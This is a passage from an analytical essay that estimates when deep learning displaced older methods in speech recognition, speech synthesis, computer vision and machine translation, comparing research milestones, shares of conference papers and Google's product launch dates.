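Given the announcement, the first launch was no later than August 2012 (2012.6). Vanhoucke wrote that "chances are" Android users were talking to a neural network, which suggests that the old system still handled some traffic.

Speed was a manageable problem. A GMM system can skip most of its bell curves for any given frame, but a network uses nearly all its weights every time. Hinton and colleagues report that one network took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, too slow for a live service. Engineers cut the time to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights less precisely and using fast instructions on ordinary processors.

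The lag to launch depends on the starting point, though less than it did for translation:

| Starting date | Lag to first launch (2012.6) |
|---|---|
| TIMIT, December 2009 (2009.9) | 2.7 years |
| Bing voice search, May 2011 (2011.4) | 1.2 years |
| Switchboard, August 2011 (2011.7) | 0.9 years |

Other Google products switched later. Google Voice, a telephone service, had transcribed voicemail with GMMs since 2009. This system had fallen far behind, so the team rebuilt it from scratch and roughly halved its errors (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*). Google announced the change in 2015, about three years after the Android launch. Google therefore took nearly four years from the Switchboard result to replace GMMs in all its speech products.

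The same post almost certainly gives the wrong date for Google's first launch of LSTM (long short-term memory) networks. These networks, which the voicemail system used, have memory cells that carry information from one frame to the next. Beaufays writes that Google first launched them in Android's recogniser in May 2012. But the paper that Vanhoucke cites for the 2012 launch describes a plain deep network without memory cells, and Deng lists Google's paper on LSTM recognisers under Interspeech 2014. In *Google voice search*, a post from six weeks later that Beaufays co-wrote, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) say that Google adopted deep networks in 2012 and present recurrent networks such as LSTMs as a later improvement.

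Beaufays may have mistyped the year or confused the two kinds of network. An analyst who trusted the post would conclude that LSTMs reached Android users about two years before Google's researchers published their results. Company posts written years after a launch, even by an engineer on the team, are weaker evidence than announcements made at the time.

### When most recognition papers used deep networks

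Nobody seems to have published the yearly share of speech recognition papers that use deep networks. The largest related count is in *NLP4NLP+5* (Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues, 2022), which covers 88,752 papers on speech and language processing from 34 conferences and journals between 1965 and 2020. Speech venues supplied 53,264 papers and language venues 40,751, with some venues counted as both. The corpus excludes workshops and preprints, so it omits the TIMIT network's first appearance.

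Mariani and colleagues calculated each term's "presence", the percentage of papers whose full text contains it. They merged spelling variants and abbreviations, so "neural nets" and "ANN" count towards "neural network", but they listed "DNN" (deep neural network) and "LSTM" separately.

In a plot of "HMM" against "neural network" from 1990 to 2020, "neural network" was slightly ahead until 1992, while early shallow networks were in fashion. "HMM" then led until 2015, although "neural network" began to climb steeply in 2013. Dating the switch by the first year "neural network" led would therefore give 1990, two decades before the decisive result.

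The 2015 crossing of the "HMM" and "neural network" curves is also a poor date for the switch. A paper on a deep recogniser that contains an HMM counts towards both terms, which kept the "HMM" curve high after researchers had given up GMMs. The corpus mixes fields, too. About 70 percent of the papers that mention HMMs come from the Interspeech series and ICASSP's speech track, so "HMM" is mainly a speech term, while "neural network" also rose because text researchers adopted neural networks.

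Mariani and colleagues published these curves without yearly values, except for the most common terms in 2020. That year "neural network" appeared in 48.3 percent of papers and "LSTM" in 35.6 percent. "Neural network" was therefore still below the 50 percent mark, even though BERT, itself a neural network, was the third most frequent technical term in the corpus. Many authors by then probably named a particular network without calling it neural.

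"DNN" declined for a similar reason. It ranked third among the most frequent terms in 2016 and 2017 and fifth in 2018, then fell out of the top ten in 2019. Researchers were writing about encoders, LSTMs and other specific kinds of network, and had not gone back to GMMs.

The data are more useful for showing when and where the change began. Mariani and colleagues trained a forecasting program on 18 years of term frequencies, used it to predict the next year's frequencies, and measured how far the 200 most common terms strayed from the prediction. Between 2011 and 2020, the gap was largest in 2012, the year after the Switchboard result. The term "DNN" appeared first in speech venues, then spread to language venues, starting with the ACL meeting. Many of the most productive authors were newcomers.

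Conference reports give better evidence about recognition itself, though none includes a proper figure for the share of papers using each method. In May 2012, IEEE's *Speech and Language Processing Technical Committee Newsletter* ran an article on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, at that year's ICASSP conference. *Deep Thoughts on ICASSP 2013* (2013), an attendee's blog post, describes a plenary talk by Hinton, three sessions named after neural networks, and rooms so full that people sat in the aisles.

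Tara Sainath of Google, writing in the SLTC Newsletter (2015), counted more than 75 papers on neural networks at Interspeech in September 2015, in more than eight dedicated sessions. Very few papers on acoustic modelling, the part of a recogniser that scores sounds, used any other method. Even the session on novel approaches consisted mostly of neural-network papers. Sainath had helped develop the method and so was not a neutral observer, but regretted the lack of alternatives and called for more.

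The share is much lower when measured against all papers at the same conference. Mariani and colleagues list 22,778 papers from 33 Interspeech-series meetings, or about 690 per meeting. If the 2015 meeting was of average size, the 75 papers Sainath counted would be 11 percent of it. The true share was higher, because papers in other sessions also used neural networks, but Sainath's count alone would put the conference far below a majority in a year when acoustic modelling had almost entirely switched.

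The majority date for acoustic modelling is therefore September 2015 (2015.7) at the latest, and very probably after Google's launch. Dong Yu, a co-author of the Switchboard paper, wrote or co-wrote about 30 percent of the papers on "DNN" in the corpus up to 2012. If half of all acoustic modelling papers had used deep networks by then, Yu would have written or co-written about 15 percent of all papers on the subject, which is implausibly high. Some early papers used other names for these networks, which weakens the calculation, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

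On this evidence the majority-to-launch lag is negative, with the launch coming up to 3.1 years before deep networks reached a majority of papers. The crowded special sessions of 2013 suggest that deep networks were still a novelty then, which would put the launch at least several months before the majority, but sessions are weak evidence about shares of papers. The result-to-majority lag, counted from the Switchboard result, was at most 4.0 years.

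The HMM itself stayed in use longer. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *IEEE ICASSP 2018 conference review* (2018) lists the main theme in speech recognition as end-to-end systems, which convert sound to text with one network, usually without an HMM. *ASR in ICASSP 2020* (2020), a researcher's notes on that year's recognition papers, reports that these systems were the most popular, but that many groups still combined networks with HMMs because the combination was hard to beat. Researchers were still using HMMs eight years after Google's launch, so by that measure the switch was unfinished.

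### Stitched recordings, HMM voices and WaveNet

A speech synthesiser has to work out how a text should sound and then produce the sound wave. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, the leading commercial systems used unit selection from the late 1990s. A professional speaker recorded tens of hours of sentences. The program picked short stretches of these recordings that suited the text and would join without an audible break, then joined them.

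HMM synthesis uses the recogniser's model in reverse, to produce speech from text. Decision trees predict the HMM's settings for each sound in its context, the HMM generates a description of the speech, and a program called a vocoder turns it into a sound wave. Researchers could train such a system on audiobooks and adapt it to a new speaker from a small sample, which unit selection couldn't do. But the vocoder's output never sounded as natural as real recordings.

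In the Blizzard Challenge, a regular contest in which teams build a voice from the same recordings and listeners rate the results, unit selection consistently sounded most natural and HMM synthesis was easiest to understand. This finding comes from King's *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech*, which reviewed more than a hundred papers by competing teams, as summarised by Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* Hybrid systems used an HMM to decide what the speech should sound like, then found recordings to match. The first voices of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used unit selection or a hybrid.

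In 2013, researchers at Google replaced the decision trees used in speech synthesis with a neural network. One of them, Andrew Senior, had also worked on Google's neural recogniser. Recognition had changed in much the same way, with a network replacing one component, but King reports that the new synthesis systems had little or no commercial use. In recognition, the network had replaced the component that was limiting accuracy, whereas the synthesiser kept its vocoder, which was its main limitation. Sainath lists about seven sessions on synthesis at Interspeech 2015 and only one on deep learning for synthesis, although hardly anyone there was still presenting acoustic models for recognition without neural networks.

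WaveNet, which Google's sister company DeepMind published in September 2016, replaced the vocoder too. It treats a recording as a sequence of samples, 16,000 for each second, and predicts each one from those before it:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

In DeepMind's listening tests in US English, WaveNet scored 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for Google's best unit selection system. But because each sample depends on the earlier ones, the program had to run the network 16,000 times in a row to produce one second of speech. King describes the original as "far too slow to deploy". The eightfold speed-up that was enough for the recognition network would have been far too small for WaveNet.

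DeepMind's engineers got around this by training a second network to imitate the first but produce all the samples at once. On 4 October 2017 they announced that WaveNet was generating the Google Assistant's voices in US English and Japanese, a thousand times faster than the original. WaveNet's first product launch was therefore in 2017.8 at the latest, 1.1 years after publication.

Hybrid systems have not been fully replaced. They need little computing power, and King notes that people can still hear them, for instance in voices that run on the device itself.

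### The mix of methods in the Blizzard Challenge

King's history of the Blizzard Challenge makes it possible to follow the researchers' side, in words if not in exact shares:

| Year | Entries | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 14 | Unit selection most natural, HMM synthesis most intelligible |
| 2008 | 19 | A hybrid most natural, HMM synthesis most intelligible |
| 2011 | 9 | All the more natural systems unit selection or hybrid, all the less natural ones HMM |
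| 2016 | 13 | Most unit selection, many of those hybrids guided by a deep network |
| 2017 | 13 | A hybrid most natural, but two systems with vocoders ranked very high, one based on WaveNet |
| 2018 | 10 | Most based on deep networks, the few that joined recordings all hybrids |
| 2019 | 24 | Most with a neural acoustic model and a neural vocoder |
| 2020 | 16 for Mandarin, 8 for Shanghainese | All neural |

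The year the new method reached a majority depends on how the method is defined. If any use of a deep network counts, it might have been as early as 2016, because many of that year's hybrid systems used one to choose recordings. If the network has to predict the sound itself, 2018 is the safest estimate. If it also has to generate the wave, as WaveNet does, the first year with clear evidence of a majority is 2019. Under the last two definitions, the Assistant launch came roughly one or two years before the majority.

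The challenge has so few entries that the share is imprecise. In a contest with ten entries, each team accounts for 10 percentage points, and a share near 50 percent has a standard error of 16 points. The 2019 challenge used Chinese for its main task and drew a record number of teams, so part of the jump from 2018 probably reflects a change in who entered. King warns that teams in a public contest may prefer proven approaches to risky new ones, which would make the challenge lag behind what the same researchers were publishing.

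WaveNet's win became decisive in 2018 at the earliest if judged by the Blizzard Challenge, the field's accepted test, where a hybrid system still ranked first for naturalness in 2017. DeepMind's own test was a fair comparison, but it was done inside one company. Google launched the new method before it had won by the field's standard.

Listeners judge each voice partly against the others in the same test, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore mixed samples from old challenges with recent neural voices and had 304 Japanese listeners rate English speech from 187 sources, including recordings of real people. The best neural voice, from a public toolkit, scored 4.33 out of 5, which was not significantly different from the 4.27 for a 2010 Blizzard entry. The most natural systems that year all relied on joined recordings.

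The speakers and recordings differed between systems, and listeners may have been responding to a pleasant voice more than to the method. The best entry from 2016 scored 3.63, lower than the best from 2013, probably for the same reason. Cooper and Yamagishi also reduced all the audio to the same modest quality, which may have hidden some of the newer systems' advantage. Even so, with the right voice, ordinary listeners in 2021 couldn't reliably tell the old method from the new one.

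## Image recognition and the vision conferences

There are no usable yearly counts of speech researchers' switch to deep networks. Computer vision, the study of how computers extract information from images, switched soon afterwards, and several people counted the papers at its conferences. Deep learning papers became the majority between 2015 and 2018, depending on the counting rule. Google had already put deep learning for images in a product by May 2013.

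### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

Until 2012, most programs for recognising objects computed features that researchers had designed by hand, then used a learning algorithm to sort images by those features. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), one of the most widely used designs, finds distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and divides the patch around each point into 16 squares. In each square it adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers per point. SIFT measures these directions relative to the main direction of the patch, so the numbers barely change if the object is rotated. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) collects similar numbers over a regular grid covering the whole image, which suits outlines such as that of a standing pedestrian.

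The second stage was usually a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. A common method for photographs grouped similar SIFT patches into a fixed list of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred in an image, and gave the counts to the classifier. Only the classifier learned from the labelled photographs. Basic SIFT ignores colour, so a classifier that used it could not learn to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one by colour.

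A convolutional neural network learns both stages together. Each unit in its first layer looks at a small patch of the image x and computes

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b))

The sum runs over the positions (a, b) in the patch, and f sets negative values to zero. The weights w are the same at every position (i, j), so a set of weights that detects a vertical edge detects it anywhere in the image. Later layers apply the same operation to the output of earlier layers and respond to larger and more complex patterns.

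Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights. Its first layer used 96 sets of weights, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. After training, many of these sets responded to edges at particular angles, much like hand-designed features, and others responded to patches of colour.

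The Toronto team entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The contest scored each program by its top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the right category was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The winning entry used some extra training images, but the team's entry without them still had an error of only 16.4 percent.

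This win was much clearer than the one in speech recognition, so the October 2012 (2012.8) contest is the obvious choice for the decisive result in image classification. Other tasks had their own tests, and an analyst studying object detection would choose a later date.

### Counting titles

Jordi Pont-Tuset, a vision researcher in Zürich, wrote a short script that counts a paper as deep learning if its title contains "deep", "cnn", "convolutional" or "neural network", ignoring case. Pont-Tuset ran it on the papers from CVPR and from ICCV, another leading vision conference, which meets every two years.

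| Meeting | Marked titles | All papers | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR, June 2013 | 4 | 471 | 0.85% | 0.4 points |
| ICCV, December 2013 | 7 | 455 | 1.54% | 0.6 points |
| CVPR, June 2014 | 20 | 540 | 3.70% | 0.8 points |
| CVPR, June 2015 | 87 | 602 | 14.45% | 1.4 points |
| ICCV, December 2015 | 76 | 526 | 14.45% | 1.5 points |
| CVPR, June 2016 | 151 | 643 | 23.48% | 1.7 points |

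The first row effectively shows the field before AlexNet. According to CVPR's *For Authors* page, papers for the 2013 meeting were due on 15 November 2012, about a month after the contest and before the AlexNet paper appeared at a conference in December. Some researchers had heard the result by the deadline, but hardly anyone had time to build on it. The June 2014 meeting was the first CVPR for which researchers had a full year to respond.

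The rule makes mistakes in both directions. CVF, the foundation that publishes the conference's papers, lists "Going Deeper With Convolutions" among those from 2015. This paper describes GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. The script marks it only because "Deeper" contains "deep", since "Convolutions" doesn't contain "convolutional". The script misses "Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-Grained Localization" from the same list, although *cvpaper.challenge in 2015* (Kataoka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2016) describes its method as combining features from three layers of a convolutional network.

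The title counts stop well short of a majority, so the date of one has to be extrapolated. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the CVPR shares for 2015 and 2016 are −1.78 and −1.18, a slope of 0.60 per year. At that pace, the log-odds would reach zero, or a share of 50 percent, after another 1.18/0.60 = 2.0 years, in mid-2018.

Raising or lowering the 2016 share by one standard error moves this date to 2018.1 or 2019.0. The choice of years changes the date more. Between 2014 and 2015 the slope was 1.48 per year, so someone extrapolating in the summer of 2015 would have predicted a majority by the autumn of 2016. A straight line fitted to all four CVPR meetings gives 2017.2.

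The title count may never have reached 50 percent. Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference statistics, lists 979 accepted papers for CVPR 2018. A majority would have needed about 490 titles containing one of the four keywords, more than three times as many as in 2016. The GitHub user lucasb-eyer (2016), in *Count approximate number of deep-learning/cnn posters in ECCV*, found 127 matches among 504 posters, or 25 percent, at ECCV, another major vision conference, in October 2016. That is hardly more than the share at CVPR that June, even though the search also accepted any title with "network" or "neural". The count is approximate because some posters appeared on the list twice.

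### Searching the text

Members of a Japanese project, including Kataoka and colleagues, read all 602 papers from CVPR 2015. They also searched the papers for "deep learning" and found it in 250 of them, or 41.5 percent, nearly three times the share that Pont-Tuset found in titles. Their survey doesn't specify which parts of the papers they searched, but 250 is far too many for titles alone. They did not publish a hand count, and nobody seems to have published a count from abstracts either, although the 2015 abstracts are available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

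One meeting doesn't give a slope, so estimating a majority date requires one from other data. The text count's 41.5 percent has log-odds of −0.34. With the title count's slope of 0.60 a year, the text count would reach 50 percent at 2016.1, about seven months after the 2015 meeting. With the steeper slope from 2014 to 2015, it would reach 50 percent at 2015.7. Counting text instead of titles moves the majority date about two and a half years earlier.

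If the 250 papers are exactly those that used deep learning, and they include all 87 with marked titles, the title rule had a recall of 35 percent. At that recall, the title share could not exceed 35 percent even if every paper used deep learning, so it could never reach a majority. Dividing the 2016 title share by this recall gives 67 percent. Interpolating between that and 41.5 percent in 2015 gives a majority date of 2015.8.

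This calculation assumes that authors were as likely to put the method in their titles in 2016 as in 2015. If they had started to leave it out because they took it for granted, the real share in 2016 was higher and the majority came slightly earlier. The text search also wrongly includes papers that use deep learning only as a baseline and misses papers that write "convolutional network" throughout. Without a hand count, it is hard to know which error is larger. The diagrams that Yang and colleagues counted began to multiply across computer science in 2015, which is consistent with a majority around the end of that year.

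### The plateau of 2015

ICCV in December 2015 had exactly the same title share as CVPR in June, and Pont-Tuset wondered at the time whether deep learning had reached a plateau. Linear interpolation of the log-odds between the 2015 and 2016 CVPR meetings gives 18.5 percent for December 2015, or 98 marked titles at ICCV instead of the actual 76. The difference is about two standard errors. Chance could explain some of it, and ICCV may also have had a different mix of topics.

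After the 2016 count rose again, Pont-Tuset suggested that deep learning had saturated in classical areas, such as object detection and image labelling, and was expanding into others. Authors in the saturated areas may also have stopped naming deep learning in their titles because everybody there used it. Either saturation or this change in titles would flatten a title count. Text searches of both 2015 meetings could help distinguish the two explanations, because if authors had only changed their titles, the share of papers mentioning deep learning anywhere in the text would have kept rising.

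There is good evidence that areas of computer vision switched to deep learning at different times. Kataoka and colleagues report that researchers first used it mainly for object recognition. They used it more for object detection, which also requires locating each object, after Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced R-CNN, which runs a convolutional network on candidate regions of the image. Work on segmentation, which labels every pixel, followed as recognition and detection became more accurate.

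In the survey's account of 3D work, by contrast, neural networks appear mostly in papers on recognising 3D shapes, while papers on camera positions and large-scale reconstruction kept to geometry and optimisation. Four of the 12 sessions of talks at CVPR 2015 were on 3D or on combining several views of a scene. The best paper award went to DynamicFusion, a system that reconstructed moving and deforming scenes in real time with a depth camera. Szeliski (2015), in *Microsoft's Rick Szeliski previews CVPR 2015*, named deep learning and modelling from depth cameras as two of the most exciting and active areas of that year's research.

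Geometry probably had less to gain from neural networks at first, because the equations that relate a camera's position to the points in its images are known exactly, so there was no hand-made guess for a network to improve on. Training data were also scarce. Kataoka, Shirakabe and colleagues (2017) argue in *cvpaper.challenge in 2016* that 3D recognition still needed a much larger collection of labelled shapes before it could have a general pretrained model like those trained on ImageNet for image recognition.

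Action recognition, the task of identifying what people are doing in a video, switched in between. At CVPR 2015, several teams were still combining convolutional networks with hand-designed descriptions of movement. In July 2017, Kataoka and colleagues wrote that the two-stream network, which uses one network for still frames and another for the motion between them, had replaced most hand-crafted approaches on the standard datasets.

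The longest series by sub-area comes from Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*. They fitted a topic model with 20 topics to the titles and abstracts of 14,686 papers from five vision conferences between 2010 and 2019, then assigned each paper to its strongest topic. The topic for deep convolutional networks grew, while the one for hand-designed local descriptors such as SIFT shrank. Object recognition peaked between 2012 and 2014 and then declined, which Kotseruba and colleagues put down to benchmarks on which there was little left to gain. (GoogLeNet had cut the top-5 error to 6.67 percent by 2014.)

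These curves are poor evidence for when most papers had switched to deep networks, because the model puts each paper under only one topic. A paper that estimates human poses with a convolutional network may count under pose estimation and add nothing to the curve for deep networks. The same rule may account for part of the decline in object recognition. Kataoka and colleagues write that papers on the subject increased dramatically after AlexNet, but the model could easily have put a paper on a new network for recognising objects under the network topic. The peak in object recognition also begins too early for AlexNet to explain all of it, since researchers submitted their papers for CVPR 2012 and 2013 before they could build on AlexNet.

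By a rough calculation, deep learning probably reached a majority among recognition papers alone between June 2014 and June 2015. Six of the 12 sessions at CVPR 2015 were on 3D, photography or image processing, which suggests that about half of the 602 papers were on recognition in a broad sense. Deep learning had a majority of those if at least 151 of the 250 papers mentioning it were on recognition and used it, which is likely given how the survey describes its use. Dividing the 20 marked titles from 2014 by the recall of 35 percent gives about 57 deep-learning papers. Even if all of them were on recognition, they would be only about a fifth of the papers in that area.

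### Google's photo search

Google had launched a product based on the new method more than a year earlier. The feature, which it presented at its developer conference in May 2013, let people search their own photographs for things like flowers or food without labelling them first. Android Police's *Google's best new unadvertised feature* (2013) reported on 21 May that visual recognition worked in the photo search of Google+, the company's social network. *Finding your photos more easily with Google Search* (Kulick, 2013) announced two days later that it also worked in the main search engine, in English, for people signed in to an account with Google+. The first launch was therefore in May 2013 (2013.4) at the latest.

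Kulick credited only "computer vision and machine learning", which could have meant SIFT and a support vector machine. The evidence for the method comes from *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), a 12 June post by a member of Google's image search team. After the contest, Google trained models similar to the Toronto network and found that they had double the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. Average precision is higher when a system ranks the right photographs above the wrong ones. Google bought the rights to the technology and, by Rosenberg's account, launched it "in just a little over six months". The launch came about seven months after the contest.

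Google adapted AlexNet for its product. The team started with about 2,000 categories taken from popular labels on Google+ and kept the 1,100 that the network recognised most precisely. They trained it on 5,000 images per category, while Rosenberg put the contest's figure at 1,000. The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a carefully framed close-up, but the network also worked on casual snapshots. It made mistakes, such as taking a donkey for a dog, but Rosenberg judged them more like human errors than the older systems' mistakes were.

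The product had no old recogniser to replace, which must have made a quick launch easier. Google's existing image search could use file names and the text of web pages, but personal photographs rarely come with either. A few wrong pictures in a search for "sunset" also did little harm. Photo search has no full replacement date because the launch added a new feature, and Google's web image search could still use text.

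Google's launch was still the first among the products considered here, provided the new method is deep learning on photographs. Shum and Merchant described years of work on Microsoft's image search in *A Behind the Scenes Look at How Bing is Improving*, but that was in August 2013, three months after Google's launch. If "the new method" meant any convolutional network, the first launch would have come at least 14 years before AlexNet, because Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a commercial system using such networks was already reading several million bank cheques a day.

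With the contest as the decisive result, the result-to-launch lag is 0.6 years. The other two lags depend on how the majority is counted:

| Counting rule | Majority date | Result-to-majority lag | Majority-to-launch lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR titles, extrapolated from 2015 and 2016 | 2018.5 | 5.7 years | −5.1 years |
| CVPR titles, line through 2013 to 2016 | 2017.2 | 4.4 years | −3.8 years |
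| "Deep learning" in the text of CVPR 2015 papers, with the title count's slope | 2016.1 | 3.3 years | −2.7 years |
| CVPR titles, corrected for recall | 2015.8 | 3.0 years | −2.4 years |
| Recognition papers at CVPR, rough estimate | 2014.5 to 2015.5 | 1.7 to 2.7 years | −1.1 to −2.1 years |

The text-based dates are the most believable for the whole conference. The last row is the fairest comparison with photo search, because photo search is a recognition product. In every row, the launch came before most papers had switched methods. Dating papers by submission, about seven months before each CVPR meeting, would shrink the gap by 0.6 years but not close it.

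Part of the gap comes from the conference calendar, since most researchers could not present a response to AlexNet at CVPR until more than a year after Google's users had the feature. Companies don't seem to have had a similar lead in published research. Kotseruba and colleagues found that papers with company authors followed much the same topic trends as purely academic ones, even as their share of papers at the five conferences rose from under 20 percent in 2010 to over 40 percent in 2019.

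## Machine translation and Google's 2016 launch

Unlike Google's photo search, which had no old system to replace, Google Translate had run on a statistical system since 2006 and was in daily use. In September 2016 Google began replacing that system with a neural network. Its engineers replaced almost all of it, whereas speech engineers had replaced only the part of the recogniser that scored sounds.

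### One network in place of many parts

Phrase-based translation grew out of IBM's word-by-word method. A program works out which words match in a large collection of translated sentences, as IBM's did. It then collects the short word sequences that match each other and stores them in a table with their probabilities. The table might list "the book" as a translation of the German "das Buch" with probability 0.8, and "this book" with probability 0.1. To translate a new sentence, a decoder cuts it into phrases, picks a translation for each and puts them in order. It searches for the translation e of the source sentence f with the highest total score:

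score(e, f) = Σ λ_k h_k(e, f)

Each h_k measures one property of the translation, such as the probability of the chosen phrases, the probability of the English under a language model, or how far the phrases have moved. The weights λ_k set how much each property counts, and engineers tune them on a small set of translated sentences.

Engineers build most of these parts separately, and the decoder translates each phrase largely independently of the others. The German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" ("I have read the book") ends with the word for "read", so the decoder has to move that word in front of "the book". Engineers usually forbid moves of more than about six words to keep the search manageable, so in longer sentences the verb can end up in the wrong place or be left out.

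Researchers first used neural networks as extra parts of this system, much as speech researchers had in the 1990s. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes early work from 2006 in which a neural language model re-scored candidate translations from a statistical system. Later networks scored phrases inside the decoder, and some brought large gains, but these systems still used the phrase table.

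An encoder-decoder network does the whole job. The encoder turns the source words into a list of vectors, x_1 to x_M, each of which is a row of numbers describing one word in its context. The decoder then produces the translation one word at a time:

P(Y | X) = P(y_1 | X) × P(y_2 | y_1, X) × … × P(y_N | y_1, …, y_{N−1}, X)

WaveNet generates sound in the same way, with samples in place of words. In the first successful versions, the decoder received the source sentence only as the encoder's final state. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, a set of talk slides, notes that such translations broke down on long sentences. Attention solved this problem. Before each output word, the network gives every source position t a score s_t, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and passes the decoder a weighted average of the vectors:

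p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_u)

a = Σ p_t x_t

When the decoder is about to produce "read", the weight on "gelesen" might be 0.8 and the weight on "habe" 0.1. The network learns these matches from pairs of translated sentences, without anyone labeling them, at the same time as it learns its other parameters. It has no phrase table, no limit on how far words can move and no separate language model.

### Candidates for the decisive result

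Researchers usually compare translation systems by BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100. It measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human translation of the same text.

Two papers from September 2014 made neural translation competitive. In one, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention. In the other, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, and two Google colleagues used a network without attention to score 34.8 BLEU on WMT's 2014 English-to-French test. That beat their phrase-based baseline, which scored 33.3, but not Edinburgh's phrase-based system, which had already reached 37.0.

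At the end of October 2014, researchers from Stanford and Google scored 37.5, the first result above 37.0, by combining several networks and adding a way of copying rare words. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, call this perhaps the first successful attempt to surpass phrase-based translation. The margin was half a point on one language pair, which is small for a decisive result.

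Neural systems entered the translation contests in 2015. The University of Montreal's system was the only purely neural entry at WMT that September, and Sennrich calls it competitive in *NMT*, a later set of slides. In December, Stanford won the English-to-German task at IWSLT, a contest on translating talks, with 30.9 BLEU to the next best team's 26.2. The win was clear, but it covered one language pair and only a few teams competed.

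WMT 2016 was a much broader test, covering news stories in 12 translation directions. According to WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), 150 annotators spent 939 hours ranking the outputs. They ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time, and each ranking of five gave ten pairwise comparisons. The organisers recalculated the system ranking on 1,000 random resamples of these comparisons, discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks, and treated systems as tied if the ranges of their remaining ranks overlapped.

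Edinburgh's neural system entered the contest in eight translation directions, winning four outright and tying for first in three. In the eighth, English to Russian, it tied for second, far behind a program from the company PROMT that still used hand-written rules 28 years after IBM's first paper.

Edinburgh's network used attention, but much of its success came from how it was trained. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, report gains of 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU over their own neural baselines. They split rare words into smaller units and added training pairs made by machine-translating news text in the target language back into the source language. Without these methods, the same type of network would probably have lost several of the translation directions it won.

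| Candidate | New method against old | Lag to Google's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first encoder-decoder paper, September 2014 | 34.8 BLEU against 37.0 for the best old system | 2.0 years |
| Several networks with rare-word copying, October 2014 | 37.5 against 37.0 | 1.9 years |
| WMT, September 2015 | Competitive | 1.0 years |
| IWSLT, December 2015 | 30.9 against 26.2 | 0.8 years |
| WMT, August 2016 | First or tied for first in 7 of 8 directions | 0.1 years |

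WMT 2016 (2016.6) is the best choice because it was the field's main contest, human judges decided it, and neural translation won across several languages. IWSLT 2015 is defensible if a single language pair is enough evidence. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, published in October 2016, also supports the WMT 2016 result. It compared neural translation with the older method on United Nations documents in all 30 directions between six languages. The neural system did as well or better in every direction except French to Spanish, and it gained between 7 and 9 BLEU points where one of the languages was Chinese.

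Google had been working on its system for almost a year by the time of the WMT result, so the lag of 0.1 years, or about six weeks, is not how long it took to build. Schuster's slides date the start of the project to September 2015 and the first results on Google's own data to February 2016. Google researchers had co-written two of the 2014 papers, so they had their own reasons to expect the method to work. The two-year lag from September 2014 is closer to the time it took to turn the idea into a product.

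### How fast the contest teams switched

Shared tasks make methods easy to count because each team enters a working system and describes it. The units below differ from year to year, so the figures show the rough size of the change more reliably than its exact size.

| WMT | Purely neural systems |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | None with attention, which nobody had yet published |
| September 2015 | 1 of 24 institutions (4%) |
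| August 2016 | At least 14 of 86 entries (16%) |
| September 2017 | At least 11 of 26 system papers by title (42%), and nearly all in fact |
| October 2018 | At least one at each of the first ten teams in the alphabetical list |

The 2016 figure is based on the system names in WMT's rankings, such as "uedin-nmt" for Edinburgh's neural system. It leaves out the anonymous online services and the entries from a separate contest on tuning. A system counts once for each translation direction it entered. Some of the other 72 entries were hybrids, such as a phrase-based system that used neural models to score its candidates, and counting those as neural would raise the share.

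The table of contents in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Second Conference on Machine Translation Proceedings* (2017) lists 26 papers on systems for the news task. Ten have "neural" in the title and one has "NMT". One describes a rule-based system. Most of the rest have titles such as "LIMSI@WMT'17", which name a team and a contest but no method. For example, Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues used phrase-based, syntax-based and neural systems across the 14 translation directions, but their title, *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (2017), mentions none of the three.

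If the true share in 2017 was between 70 and 100 percent, interpolating from 16 percent in 2016 puts the majority date between 2017.0 and 2017.3. The lag from result to majority is then 0.4 to 0.7 years, far shorter than in computer vision. Google launched in September 2016, 0.3 to 0.6 years before the majority date. But teams submitted their translations about four months before each conference. Using submission dates puts the majority date between 2016.7 and 2017.0, so researchers and Google switched at almost the same time.

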